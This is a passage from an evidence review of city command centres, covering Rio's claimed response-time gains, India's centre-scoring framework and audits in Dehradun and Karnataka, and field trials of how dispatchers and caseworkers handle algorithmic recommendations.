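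The most repeated figure for a whole centre is that Rio's centre cut emergency response time by 30%. The Guangzhou Award entry gives the figure in one sentence, without the years, the original response time or a definition of an emergency. In September 2013, *Why Rio's citywide control center has become world famous* (Berst, 2013) repeated it from a CNN story. Berst chaired the Smart Cities Council, an industry group whose lead partners included IBM, which had set up the centre. The article defended the centre against IBM's competitors, one of whom had dismissed it as 20 video feeds on a wall.

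The claim can be traced back only to that CNN story, which quoted the mayor who had commissioned the centre. Neither Berst nor the award entry gives response times from before or after, so they provide no measurement to check. Berst offers two explanations for the gain: forecasts that send crews where they will be needed, and more than 20 agencies working in one place. Only the forecasts would make the gain proactive, since sharing a room would just help agencies react faster.

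The 30% seems to refer to traffic, since the award entry follows it with a sentence about sending traffic teams to incidents. It probably doesn't cover ambulances or police cars. CfDS's *Rio de Janeiro's Smart City* (2021) reports that the city's five emergency phone lines run through a separate centre for security.

Measured response times also depend on when timing starts. Suppose someone reports a crash 10 minutes after it happens and a crew takes another 20 minutes to arrive. If an operator spots the next crash on camera after one minute and the crew again takes 20 minutes, the total falls from 30 minutes to 21, a 30% cut. A dispatch log that starts timing when a crash is reported or spotted would show 20 minutes in both cases.

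A shared room could save time in other ways. In minutes from the city's planning institute, the Instituto Pereira Passos (2023), a speaker from the centre says residents often report a hole in the road to a radio station instead of the city. The station tells the centre, which checks that the hole exists and calls out every department needed. That could well be quicker than residents contacting departments one by one, but it is entirely reactive.

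Rio should have some of the data needed to test the claim, because IBM's alert system tracked each response from start to finish. The system was introduced after the centre opened, so its data could be used to compare 2013 with 2011 but not with 2010. A proper test would need the departments' own logs from before the centre opened.

Case studies don't supply the missing evidence. The Centre for Public Impact credits the command centre with better cooperation between agencies and smoother traffic, but gives no figures for either. The Inter-American Development Bank's *International Case Studies of Smart Cities* relies on site visits, publications and interviews with city officials, which are better suited to describing how the centre works than to measuring its effect.

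The mayor told CNN that "the biggest benefits are the bad things that don't happen". If so, response time is a poor measure, because a flood prevented by cleaning a drain has no response time. Prevention can even raise the average response time. If a city has ten easy incidents that take 20 minutes each and ten hard ones that take 60, its average is 40 minutes. Preventing five of the easy ones raises the average to about 47.

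### What the study of 187 Chinese cities measured

*Could a Smart City Ameliorate Urban Traffic Congestion?* (2020) has a comparison group, which Rio lacks. It used difference-in-differences on 187 Chinese cities from 2008 to 2017 to compare those that joined a programme with those that didn't. Joining significantly reduced congestion, and the effect grew over time.

The programme was China's national smart-city pilot scheme, launched in 2012. It offered cities development plans, technical standards and financial support. Cities could use this support for road sensors, bus cards, electronic tolls or projects unrelated to traffic, and the paper acknowledges that transport may not have been every city's first choice. A pilot city might have had no command centre, and a city outside the scheme might have had one, since local governments were already making smart-city plans before 2012.

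The result is weak evidence about the effect of command centres. Suppose congestion fell by 5% more in pilot cities, and that 40% of pilot cities and 20% of the others had a centre. If centres caused the whole difference, each one would have had to cut congestion by 25%, because they were only 20 percentage points more common in pilot cities. Better public transport, which the study did find in pilot cities, could equally explain the whole difference, even if the centres had no effect.

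The researchers also matched pilot cities with similar ones to reduce bias from any differences that existed before the pilots. Matching can account only for recorded characteristics, and a mayor's energy usually isn't recorded.

### How India scores its centres

India has made the most systematic attempt to grade whole centres. The Ministry of Housing and Urban Affairs explains its 2023 framework by comparing a command centre with a hospital. Part A grades management, which the ministry likens to a hospital's machines, doctors and range of departments. Part B is supposed to grade impact, which it likens to whether the patients recover. The ministry writes that doing well on Part A is necessary but not sufficient.

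Part B mostly counts activity, though. Half of its marks depend on how many uses the centre has in operation and how many sectors they cover. The other half comes from an assessment of at least five of those uses. Combining the two halves gives these weights:

| What earns marks for impact | Marks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Number of uses in operation | 37.5 |
| Number of sectors they cover | 12.5 |
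| Complaints resolved on time | 7.5 |
| Practice drills | 7.5 |
| Planned targets that the city met | 5 |
| Estimated share of residents who benefit | 5 |
| Targets identified and sent to the department | 5 |
| Insights shared with the department | 5 |
| Written procedure for the use | 5 |
| Money earned | 3.5 |
| Other effects on the city | 3.5 |
| Money saved | 3 |

Only four of these rows can measure a result for residents: complaints, planned targets, the share who benefit and other effects. Together they are worth 21 marks, so a city could score zero on all four and still get 79. The ministry rounds that to 80, which is four stars out of five.

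Even those 21 marks are a weak test. Each city chooses its own targets, and the chief executive of its Smart City company approves the results. Meeting seven easy targets earns twice as many marks as meeting three hard ones. The complaints measure is better designed, because a city loses marks in proportion to the share of complaints that residents reopen, but a generous deadline would still make it easier to pass.

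Marks for insights depend on how many the centre sends, so a centre that sends six in six months gets full marks even if the department ignores them all. The ministry asks for before-and-after figures on money saved, but not for a comparison with a place without a centre.

The framework may still help cities find gaps, which is its main purpose. Cities assess themselves every quarter, and the ministry also planned for outside teams to visit and check. A commissioner who learns that a third of the sensors are not working can act on it. But a high score is weak evidence that roads reopen sooner.

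### What the auditor found in Dehradun

Dehradun, the capital of the Indian state of Uttarakhand, signed a contract with Hewlett Packard Enterprise for its command centre in July 2019. The centre was due in May 2020 but opened in March 2022. By December 2023 it had cost about 2.6 billion rupees. The most detailed public account of its performance is *Implementation of Smart Cities Mission in Dehradun*, by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India.

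On 7 November 2023 the auditors inspected the equipment with a representative of the city's Smart City company. The contract required at least 97% of the field equipment to be working, measured monthly.

| Equipment | Installed | Working | Share working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance cameras | 517 | 505 | 98% |
| Traffic lights | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Loudspeaker systems | 24 | 17 | 71% |
| Number-plate readers | 29 | 20 | 69% |
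| Emergency call boxes | 107 | 60 | 56% |
| Electronic message boards | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| Environmental sensors | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| Red-light violation detectors | 105 | 56 | 53% |
| Speed detectors | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Smart traffic sensors | 76 | 21 | 28% |

The inspection covered only one day and may have been unrepresentative, but the company accepted the finding and blamed the unforeseen dismantling of equipment. Some of this equipment was dismantled for the company's own road-building project, which ran through 16 junctions where the contractor had installed devices. The auditors put the cost of removing and reinstalling these devices at 7 million rupees.

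The cameras, the only equipment that met the contract, show operators what is happening now. The traffic sensors, which did worst, supply the counts that software needs to adjust the lights or forecast a queue. The 28% figure could overstate their usefulness, since adaptive signals need data from every approach to a junction. About a quarter of junctions might have kept all their sensors if roadworks had disabled whole junctions at a time, but hardly any would have if the failures were scattered.

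India's scoring system would have hidden most of this. Across all ten types, 771 of 1,011 devices worked, or 76%. The ministry would give a city with that record over the 90-day scoring period 15 marks out of 20, the score for anything from 76% to 90%. Excluding the cameras, only 54% of the devices worked, which would earn no marks.

Repairing the environmental sensors wouldn't have helped much. The company bought them without consulting the state pollution board, which already ran four monitoring stations in the city. The sensors measured only six of the twelve pollutants in the national air-quality standards. The city's message boards showed the pollution board's readings instead, and the auditors judged the 26 million rupees spent on the sensors unfruitful.

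The waste module failed for a different reason. It combined GPS on the trucks, tags on houses, sensors in bins and face recognition for staff, so the centre could follow the whole collection round live. It was ready in March 2022, but the municipal corporation, which collects the waste, had still not used it by February 2025. The Smart City company sent letters in April and December 2022. A steering committee and a task force with members from several departments already existed, but neither got the corporation to use it.

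The centre was also exposed to the disasters it was supposed to manage. It was in an earthquake zone, and cloudbursts had caused near-flash floods in the area in August 2021 and August 2023. The state's data centre was in the same building, and the command centre opened without a disaster recovery site, a second location from which staff could restore the systems. The company had planned to use the state IT agency's backup site for free, but the agency then decided to charge 5.7 million rupees a year.

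Security checks had lapsed as well. An outside firm tested 14 of the centre's applications before the opening, as the contract required, but the contract didn't provide for later tests. The certificates expired in February 2023, and nobody had renewed them by the time of the audit, even though five applications, including the one for adaptive traffic signals, had changed version. Government guidelines call for a test every six months or whenever the code changes.

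### What the centre did well

The same auditors listed several good results. Traffic police used the centre's detection system to issue 173,618 fines between late 2020 and November 2023. Staff gave police 748 leads from camera footage, one of which helped find a missing child. After a camera caught an accident live, an ambulance and police reached the site. During a dengue outbreak in autumn 2023, the centre ran a helpline and helped get blood and platelets to patients on time.

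The best argument for having a command centre comes from the pandemic. Dehradun used its centre for a Covid-19 war room with a map-based tracker, a round-the-clock helpline and travel passes for the whole state, and won an award for it in 2021. This was before the centre formally opened, so the value probably came more from the room, phone lines and staff than from the finished software. A city can't easily assemble those in the first week of an emergency. But none of these results was tested against a comparison, and apart from the dengue and Covid-19 work, they came from noticing events after they had happened.

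Dehradun's best-measured success came from a single tool. A separate project automated the city's water pumps and cut the electricity bill for May to December 2023 to 277 million rupees, 30% below the estimated 396 million it would otherwise have been. The contractor earned a share of the savings, so the contract had to define how to estimate the bill without automation. Both the contractor and the Smart City company gain from a high estimate, so someone else should check it. Even so, the evidence for this project is far better than the evidence for the command centre.

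### Seven centres in Karnataka

A second audit shows that Dehradun wasn't unusual. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Smart City Mission* (2026) covers seven cities in the southern state of Karnataka. All their command centres opened late, between October 2020 and October 2023. Tumakuru's was ten months late, and Davanagere's was more than three years late.

Some centres opened before they were finished. Five of the cities were supposed to share a state data centre and a common software platform by 2019, but the contractor hadn't completed them by May 2024. By then, Cisco had announced that it would stop selling the part of the platform it made.

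In Hubballi-Dharwad, the police surveillance system remained separate from the command centre despite repeated letters to the police. The operator of the city's rapid bus line didn't supply its camera locations or route data. The centre also lacked links to disaster management systems and environmental sensors. The state government told the Comptroller and Auditor General of India that some departments' own systems weren't ready and that others refused to share data for security reasons. The refusals may be reasonable, since police have good grounds to ask who else can watch their cameras, but somebody needs to settle who gets access before the city builds a centre that depends on shared data.

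Four cities spent 154 million rupees on waste-tracking technology. The auditors concluded that none of the departments concerned had used it, but their own figures for Belagavi show partial use. Collectors there scanned between 56% and 73% of the 112,704 tags on houses in May 2024, which might be enough to spot a street that trucks keep missing.

Whether vehicle tracking stays in use depends a lot on the department. In Belagavi, GPS devices were live in 21 of 35 ambulances, but those in waste trucks, buses and fire engines were inactive or scrapped. In Mangaluru, they were live in 114 of 118 waste trucks and in every tracked ambulance and fire engine, but in only 8 of 35 buses. Both cities are in the same state and bought the same kind of equipment under the same programme, so the technology alone can't explain the difference.

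Consultants had written impact reports on 356 of the 562 Smart City projects that the seven cities had completed. None compared the results with the city's original goals.

### Why centres stay reactive

Reactive work needs only a camera, a phone and someone to call, whereas proactive work needs sensors, records, forecasts, triggers and crews, and stops if any one of these is missing. If each of the five works 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five work at once only 33% of the time.

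Command centres often lack the cooperation they need from city departments. A centre can pass on a complaint about uncollected rubbish even if the waste department hasn't adopted its software, but to predict which streets the trucks will miss tomorrow, it needs the department's data every day. Departments rarely supply that for a system they didn't ask for. The Karnataka auditors blamed the low use of several technologies on cities choosing them without considering the people who would use them.

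Command centres need someone senior who insists on getting things done. The Smart City companies were supposed to have full-time chief executives, partly to speed up decisions, but Shivamogga had none for its first five years and Mangaluru had none for at least two years from October 2020. Officials with other duties did the job instead. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India found that Dehradun's company also had no full-time chief executive or finance controller.

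Contract staff face a similar limit. An operator who works for the system integrator can log a flooded road and phone the drainage department, but is in a weak position to tell the department's engineers to move a pump based on a forecast. A city can also lose experienced operators when a contract ends. Dehradun's covers 60 months of operation from March 2022, so the people who know which alarms are usually false could leave with the contractor in 2027.

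Contract terms help only if the city enforces them. In Bengaluru, the consultant overseeing the delayed command centre recommended a penalty of 29 million rupees. The board settled on 2,000 rupees a day, which came to 783,000 rupees, less than 3% of the recommended amount, according to *Financial Management*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's Karnataka audit. A contractor who expects such a small penalty has little reason to keep traffic sensors at 97%.

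### Who pays now

The national Smart Cities Mission ended on 31 March 2025. Chatterjee (2025), in *Smart cities' command rooms face uncertainty*, put the running cost of a centre at 20 to 30 million rupees a year and asked how the centres would survive without national and state grants, given that most cities have weak finances. Dehradun's operating contract costs much more, about 119 million rupees a year after cuts. The two figures may cover different things, since a contract that includes repairing a thousand street devices costs more than staffing a room.

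National funding for the Mission fell from 21 billion rupees in 2024–25 to zero in the 2025–26 revised estimates and the 2026–27 budget, according to PRS Legislative Research, an Indian institute that analyses legislation and budgets. Its list of the ministry's main schemes includes no replacement funding for the command centres. That leaves cities, states and the centres' own earnings to fund them, in a mix that probably differs from city to city. No national breakdown of who pays for the 100 centres seems to be public.

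General grants could cover the running costs. India's Finance Commission, which recommends how to share tax revenue, has proposed basic grants to city governments of about 464 billion rupees a year from 2026 to 2031. Running 100 centres at 30 million rupees each would take 0.6% of that, or 2.6% at Dehradun's rate. But the grants are for every city government in India, and a commissioner who spends them on a command centre has less for drains and trucks.

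Earning the money to run a centre is harder than the Mission assumed. Dehradun's contractor suggested advertising, public Wi-Fi and selling data, but two years after the centre opened, the city's smart city company had adopted none of these. Traffic fines raised 50 million rupees in three years, which would cover about a seventh of the operating contract if the centre kept all of it. But the fines went through the traffic police, and the company had only proposed receiving a share. Sanyal (2025) names Agartala, Indore and Vadodara as cities whose centres have sustainable business models, so earning enough may be possible in some places.

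Relying on their own revenue could also push centres further towards reactive operation. The ministry gives centres marks for the share of running costs they cover themselves. A number-plate reader can bring in fines, while a water sensor under a road earns nothing even if it saves cars from damage. A centre that can afford to maintain only one of them will probably choose the number-plate reader.

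### How to measure what a centre adds

Karnataka's seven centres opened over three years, so for a while some cities had one and similar cities in the same state didn't. This unplanned difference came close to a useful experiment. An evaluator could compare how long cities with and without a centre took to resolve complaints about flooded roads, before and after the centres opened.

Belagavi and Tumakuru opened their centres first, in October 2020, and no other centre opened until February 2022. Suppose the average time fell from 50 hours to 35 in those two cities, and from 60 to 52 in the other five. The estimated effect of the centres would be a reduction of seven hours, because the other eight hours of the drop in Belagavi and Tumakuru would probably have happened anyway.

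With only seven cities, the result could still be due to chance. Even if the centres did nothing, the two early cities would show the largest improvement of any pair about one time in 21, since seven cities form 21 possible pairs. The order in which the centres opened wasn't random either, and a city that opens its centre on time may simply be better run. The first 16 months also fell during the pandemic.

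Once Belagavi has a centre, it is no longer a fair comparison for Shivamogga, whose centre opened in March 2023. If Belagavi's centre is still improving, the comparison will understate Shivamogga's gain. Evaluators should therefore compare each new centre only with cities that don't have one yet, and after October 2023 there were none left in the state. Because a department may start using the system years after the official opening, or never, evaluators should record both the opening date and the date of first use.

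A better design would compare zones within one city. Bengaluru's centre, for example, has eight zonal offices under it. A city like that could install water sensors in every zone, record response times for a year, and then connect two zones to the centre every three months in random order. Since all the zones would already have sensors, the difference in response times between connected and unconnected zones would measure the effect of the centre itself.

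Smaller effects take more incidents to detect. A common rule of thumb is n = 16σ²/δ², where n is the number of incidents in each group, σ is the standard deviation of response times and δ is the difference to detect. If roads take four hours to reopen on average, with a standard deviation of three hours, detecting a 30% improvement takes about 100 incidents with the centre and 100 without. Detecting a 10% improvement takes about 900 of each. Incidents in the same storm tend to have similar outcomes, so the city would need more incidents than this, spread over many storms.

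The times should come from records that exist whether or not a centre does, such as the complaints line or the GPS tracks of buses, which show when a road became passable again. Otherwise better record-keeping could be mistaken for a change in service. Every time should be measured from the same starting point. The evaluator should also measure the share of crews that set out before anybody reported a problem, which would show whether the city had become more proactive. Whether those trips were worthwhile would depend on how many of the sites would have flooded without them.

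Dehradun made such measurement a condition of payment in its water contract. A city could do the same in a command-centre contract if it recorded a year of response times before the contractor switched anything on.

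## Do human operators catch bad recommendations and follow good ones?

Command centres often have a person check an AI recommendation before a crew acts on it. The check helps only if that person is much more likely to reject bad advice than good advice. In field studies, trained staff have sometimes done this and sometimes rejected advice that was better than their own judgement.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows that the advice is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it also makes people overlook problems that the system fails to flag. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore a useful tool, often after seeing it make a mistake.

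### What a check has to achieve

Suppose software makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, such as whether to send a crew, and 80 are right. If an operator rejects a wrong recommendation, the city makes the right decision.

| Operator | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 |
| Approves 95% at random | 1 | 4 | 77 |
| Overrides 30% at random | 6 | 24 | 62 |
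| Rejects half the wrong advice and 5% of the right | 10 | 4 | 86 |

The operator who approves nearly everything catches one error in 20 and introduces four new ones. The operator who overrides at random lowers the system's accuracy from 80% to 62%.

If accepting a wrong recommendation does as much harm as rejecting a right one, an operator improves on a system that is right 80% of the time only if they are more than four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. In general, this ratio must exceed p/(1 − p), where p is the share of recommendations that are right. For a system that is right 95% of the time, it must exceed 19, so a more accurate system is harder for an operator to improve on. If accepting a wrong recommendation does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the required ratio halves.

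### The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest trial

Emergency dispatchers have to recognise a cardiac arrest over the phone and talk the caller through chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether software could help. From September 2018 to December 2019, a model analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. The researchers then used the national cardiac arrest registry to identify which patients had had a cardiac arrest.

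| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The difference in recognition could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). But across all 1,110 cardiac arrests in the calls the model processed, it identified 85.0% and the dispatchers 77.5%.

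The trial's design partly explains this. It counted only cardiac arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without alerts. The alerts could therefore raise recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, but Blomberg and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a gain of 10. By a rough calculation, the results are consistent with anything from a two-point loss to a seven-point gain.

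The alerts also usually failed to persuade dispatchers who would otherwise have missed a cardiac arrest. At the rate in the group without alerts, dispatchers would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests, and with alerts they still missed 22. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), co-written by two of the trial's researchers, suggests that dispatchers didn't trust the system because it raised many false alarms and showed neither its confidence nor which part of the conversation had triggered the alert.

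About four in five alerts were false, so dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical. But Blomberg and colleagues estimate that following every alert would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests across both groups and sent out 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of only 2.7%. Many cities would accept 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest identified if they had the vehicles.

The trial can't show whether dispatchers came to rely on the alerts. It randomised only the calls that the model flagged, so it had no comparison group for the 15% of cardiac arrests that the model missed. Reliance would have done the most harm in those calls, if dispatchers took the absence of an alert to mean that the patient was not in cardiac arrest.

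### Two patients and one ambulance

A later trial in Sweden had a better result. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,245 occasions between 2021 and 2024 when at least two low-priority patients were waiting for the next free ambulance. The dispatcher pressed a button to compare them, and in a random half of cases the software then marked the patient it rated as most at risk. A decision counted as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be worst.

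| Who chose the patient | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers alone | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the software | 68.3% |
| Software, if dispatchers had always followed it | 72.2% |

Dispatchers chose the same patient as the software 80.9% of the time when they could see its advice, and 54.0% when they couldn't. They overrode the advice in 19.1% of cases, which lowered their overall accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. In those cases, their choice was correct about 20 points less often than the software's.

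The evidence is fragile. The improvement from 62.5% to 68.3% was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that rerunning the estimates for missing vital signs can move the result to either side of the significance threshold. The trial ended before reaching its planned 1,500 cases. Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated the randomisation when they were assigned no advice, which weakens the comparison but suggests that they valued the tool.

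The Swedish dispatchers may have been more willing to take advice because their task was different. They had to choose somebody, and they asked for the advice when they were choosing. The Copenhagen alerts interrupted conversations with frightened callers, and most of the alerts were wrong.

These two trials are the only randomised ones among the 18 studies that *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found for 2021 to August 2026. It rates the Swedish trial as having a high risk of bias and the Danish one as raising some concerns. Larger claims come from studies with weaker designs. *Implementation of an ai-enabled multimodal emergency care system* reports that the median emergency response time in Anyang, China, fell from 9.8 to 6.7 minutes after an AI-enabled system was introduced. It compared one period with an earlier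 one, so it can't show what the operators' judgement contributed.

### Child-welfare workers and the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to an experiment on how people respond to bad recommendations. Since August 2016, workers on the county's child-welfare hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a report. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker can decline it only with a supervisor's approval. For part of the first 17 months, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the inputs, and some families got the wrong score.

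De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been. Workers investigated 66% of cases marked mandatory, but 57% of those the software had marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Later home visits supported these choices. More than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

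The workers had modest success with high scores. They rejected 43% of the mistaken mandatory cases, compared with 34% of mandatory cases overall. That ratio is far below the four-to-one an operator would need in the example above. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because a worker may have a good reason to refuse an investigation even when the score is correct, for instance if somebody visited the family recently.

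De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers caught errors because they could hear the caller and look up the family's records themselves. The workers had time to do so and had learned the job before the tool existed. It is unclear whether workers hired later would do as well. An operator who sees only a red dot on a map is in a worse position, because a dot based on a faulty gauge looks the same as any other.

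### The case against relying on human review

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies rest on the untested assumption that people can do the job. If they can't, the rule does harm, because an agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing to the person overseeing it. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) summarises an article in which he extends the warning to policies that ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

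Operators' own biases can also affect which recommendations they accept. In two experiments on judging teachers' performance, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert when other evidence contradicted the advice. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The equivalent in a control room would be an operator who questions a recommended police patrol in one neighbourhood but approves the same recommendation in another. A centre could look for this by comparing approval rates for similar recommendations across neighbourhoods.

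According to *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers who used a mock crime-prediction system trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. An officer who only accepts advice they already agree with makes the same decisions as they would without the software, so bad recommendations do no harm and good ones don't help.

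Laboratory results probably overstate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that found it recruited paid online participants with no stake in the answer.

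### The strongest reply

Green's critics can point to a randomised trial in which people with an algorithm did better than people without one. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 reports to a county child-protection agency in the United States. The teams deciding whom to investigate could consult a risk score for a random set of families. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, and the agency carried out no more investigations than before.

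The teams didn't choose which families to investigate by score alone. The algorithm predicted which children the agency would later remove from their homes, while the workers seem to have considered whether a visit would change anything. Similarly, a drainage engineer would send a pump elsewhere if it would be useless at the underpass most likely to flood.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This evidence is weaker because nobody could legally or practically let the algorithm decide for real families, so the researchers had to model what would have happened. In Allegheny, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) similarly found that the workers' decisions had much smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities than the algorithm's would have had alone.

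A trial at Peru's environmental enforcement agency tested the removal of human judgement by letting an algorithm assign legal cases to some analysts while managers chose cases for the others. Automatic assignment cut the share of cases finished on time by about 5 percentage points, from a base of about 40% (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026, *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*). Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm didn't account for analysts' skills. Suggested completion dates, which analysts could ignore, raised timely completion by about 4 points, mostly in cases that managers had assigned.

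Sending crews to flooded roads is a similar matching problem. A drainage supervisor may know which crew can fix an old pump, and the shift database probably doesn't record that. But the result comes from one algorithm, which also had to even out workloads, in an agency that had just taken on dozens of temporary analysts. Ferreira and Cermeño León didn't test a version that let managers override the assignments.

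Human review therefore helps when the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacks. The Swedish dispatchers had spoken to the nurses who took the calls, but the software had already processed the nurses' notes, which may be why the dispatchers' overrides added so little.

### What helps an operator judge advice

The easiest condition to check is whether operators have enough time. If 40 recommendations arrive during the worst hour of a storm and each takes three minutes to verify, one operator can properly verify 20 of them in that hour. *Green* (Hindi, 2025) makes the same point about officials in general, who "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. It is less clear how much time pressure itself increases automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, suggests that the effect depends on the task.

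Information from an independent source helps an operator more than a longer look at the same data. For a flood warning, that source might be a live camera at the underpass or a call to the bus driver who has just passed through. An operator can also write down a judgement before seeing the software's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an experiment comparing cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified an aircraft, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. A control room that recorded both answers would learn how often the advice changed a decision and whether the change improved it.

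In Sweden, showing dispatchers how confident the software was made little difference to whether they followed its advice. The tool marked its advice red when its confidence was high and orange when it was low. High-confidence advice was correct 78.5% of the time and low-confidence advice 67.4%, yet dispatchers followed them almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). Using the confidence level to choose between the software's judgement and the dispatcher's might work better. Spangler and colleagues calculated that following the software when its confidence was high, and the dispatcher when it was low, would have been correct 71.8% of the time, almost as often as always following the software.

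Explanations can help or hinder people in catching a system's errors. Amann and colleagues write that users can spot a misleading input by seeing what the system relied on, but they also cite evidence that a transparent model can make errors harder to notice because people have more to read. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether displaying the Allegheny tool's inputs would have helped workers find the fault or led them to trust the summary and stop opening the records.

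Recording why operators override recommendations would help with faults like that one. Workers quietly corrected individual cases, but engineers can't tell from a correction what went wrong. If operators had to choose a reason from a short list, such as "reading looks wrong", "no crew available" or "other priority", repeated choices of "reading looks wrong" would point to a broken sensor. The list would also separate inaccurate advice from advice that the city has good reasons to refuse, such as the signal timings that Boston's engineers turned down or reversed. Lee and colleagues recommend recording the software's output, the override and the final decision so that somebody can audit them.

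Feedback on results would let operators improve, but simply using a tool doesn't seem to provide it. In Sweden, the dispatchers got no better at making unaided decisions over nearly four years, and became no more or less willing to follow the tool. The intervention, as Spangler and colleagues describe it, didn't include telling dispatchers what happened to each patient. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends experimental designs for studying this kind of long-term use, which a single laboratory session can't reproduce.

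Flood recommendations that operators reject are especially useful for feedback. If no crew goes to pump an underpass, operators can see whether it floods, which they can't see when pumping succeeds. These cases are a skewed sample, because operators reject the recommendations they find least convincing, but a monthly list of rejections and what followed would take almost no work to produce.

Real operations produce bad recommendations too rarely to test whether operators catch them, but drills can include them deliberately. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on urgent trauma decisions, gave each participant 12 AI recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong. A command centre could include wrong recommendations in its flood exercises and count how many its operators catch, along with how many right ones they refuse. Some exercises should leave out the software so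 that newer staff learn to read the gauges themselves.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) tested an AI support system in a simulated chemical-plant control room and reported lower perceived workload and better situational awareness. These results are somewhat encouraging, but they don't show whether operators caught bad recommendations and followed good ones. The lower workload could mean that operators had more time to check the advice, or that they checked it less.

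### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue occurs when people stop responding to alarms because there are too many or because most are false. False alarms are hard to avoid when the event is rare. In Copenhagen, the model correctly gave no alert on 97.4% of calls without a cardiac arrest. Only 1,110 of 169,049 calls involved one, so the 2.6% error rate on the other 168,000 produced about 4,400 false alerts, compared with about 940 true ones.

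The dispatchers' indifference more likely came from the low share of correct alerts than from the number of alerts, which was only about five a day across the whole service. A command centre with hundreds of sensors would have both too many alerts and a low share of correct ones.

Requiring two independent signals sharply reduces false alarms. If a water gauge and a camera each raise a false alarm on 10% of dry evenings, and their errors are unrelated, both do so on only 1%. But the centre would also miss more floods, because if each detects 90% of floods, both detect only 81%. A centre could use one signal for a low-effort response, such as turning a camera towards the road, and wait for both before sending a crew. Similarly, a Copenhagen alert, which is right 18% of the time, is too unreliable to declare a cardiac arrest but is enough reason to ask again whether the patient is breathing.

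Merging alerts also helps. If 15 sensors along one drain exceed their alert thresholds in the same storm, the operator needs only one message about the drain.

### When to act first and review later

Waiting for an operator's approval can cause harm when an event moves quickly. Suppose a sensor can lower a barrier to close an underpass, and 90 of every 100 triggers are real floods. Each needless closure costs 2,000 in delays, so automatic closing wastes 20,000 per 100 triggers. If an operator must approve each closure, a perfect operator prevents all ten needless ones but takes five minutes to respond. If a car drives into the water during those minutes in one real flood in 30, at a cost of 30,000 each time, the delay costs 90,000. Automatic closing is cheaper as long as more than about one delay in 135 traps a car. After the barrier closes, the operator can check the camera and decide whether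 to reopen the road.

Operators also forget or decline to approve recommendations. Danish dispatchers can alert trained volunteers near a cardiac arrest, but *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports that dispatchers in the Capital Region did so in only 57% of eligible cases. The service has since changed the system to make it more consistent. Another remedy would be to send the alert automatically and let the dispatcher cancel it. Alerting volunteers raised no safety concerns in a trial (European Society of Cardiology, 2026), so a needless alert probably does little harm. Alerting them in the other 43% of cases may also bring little benefit, because the volunteers increased resuscitation by bystanders but did not significantly improve 30-day survival.

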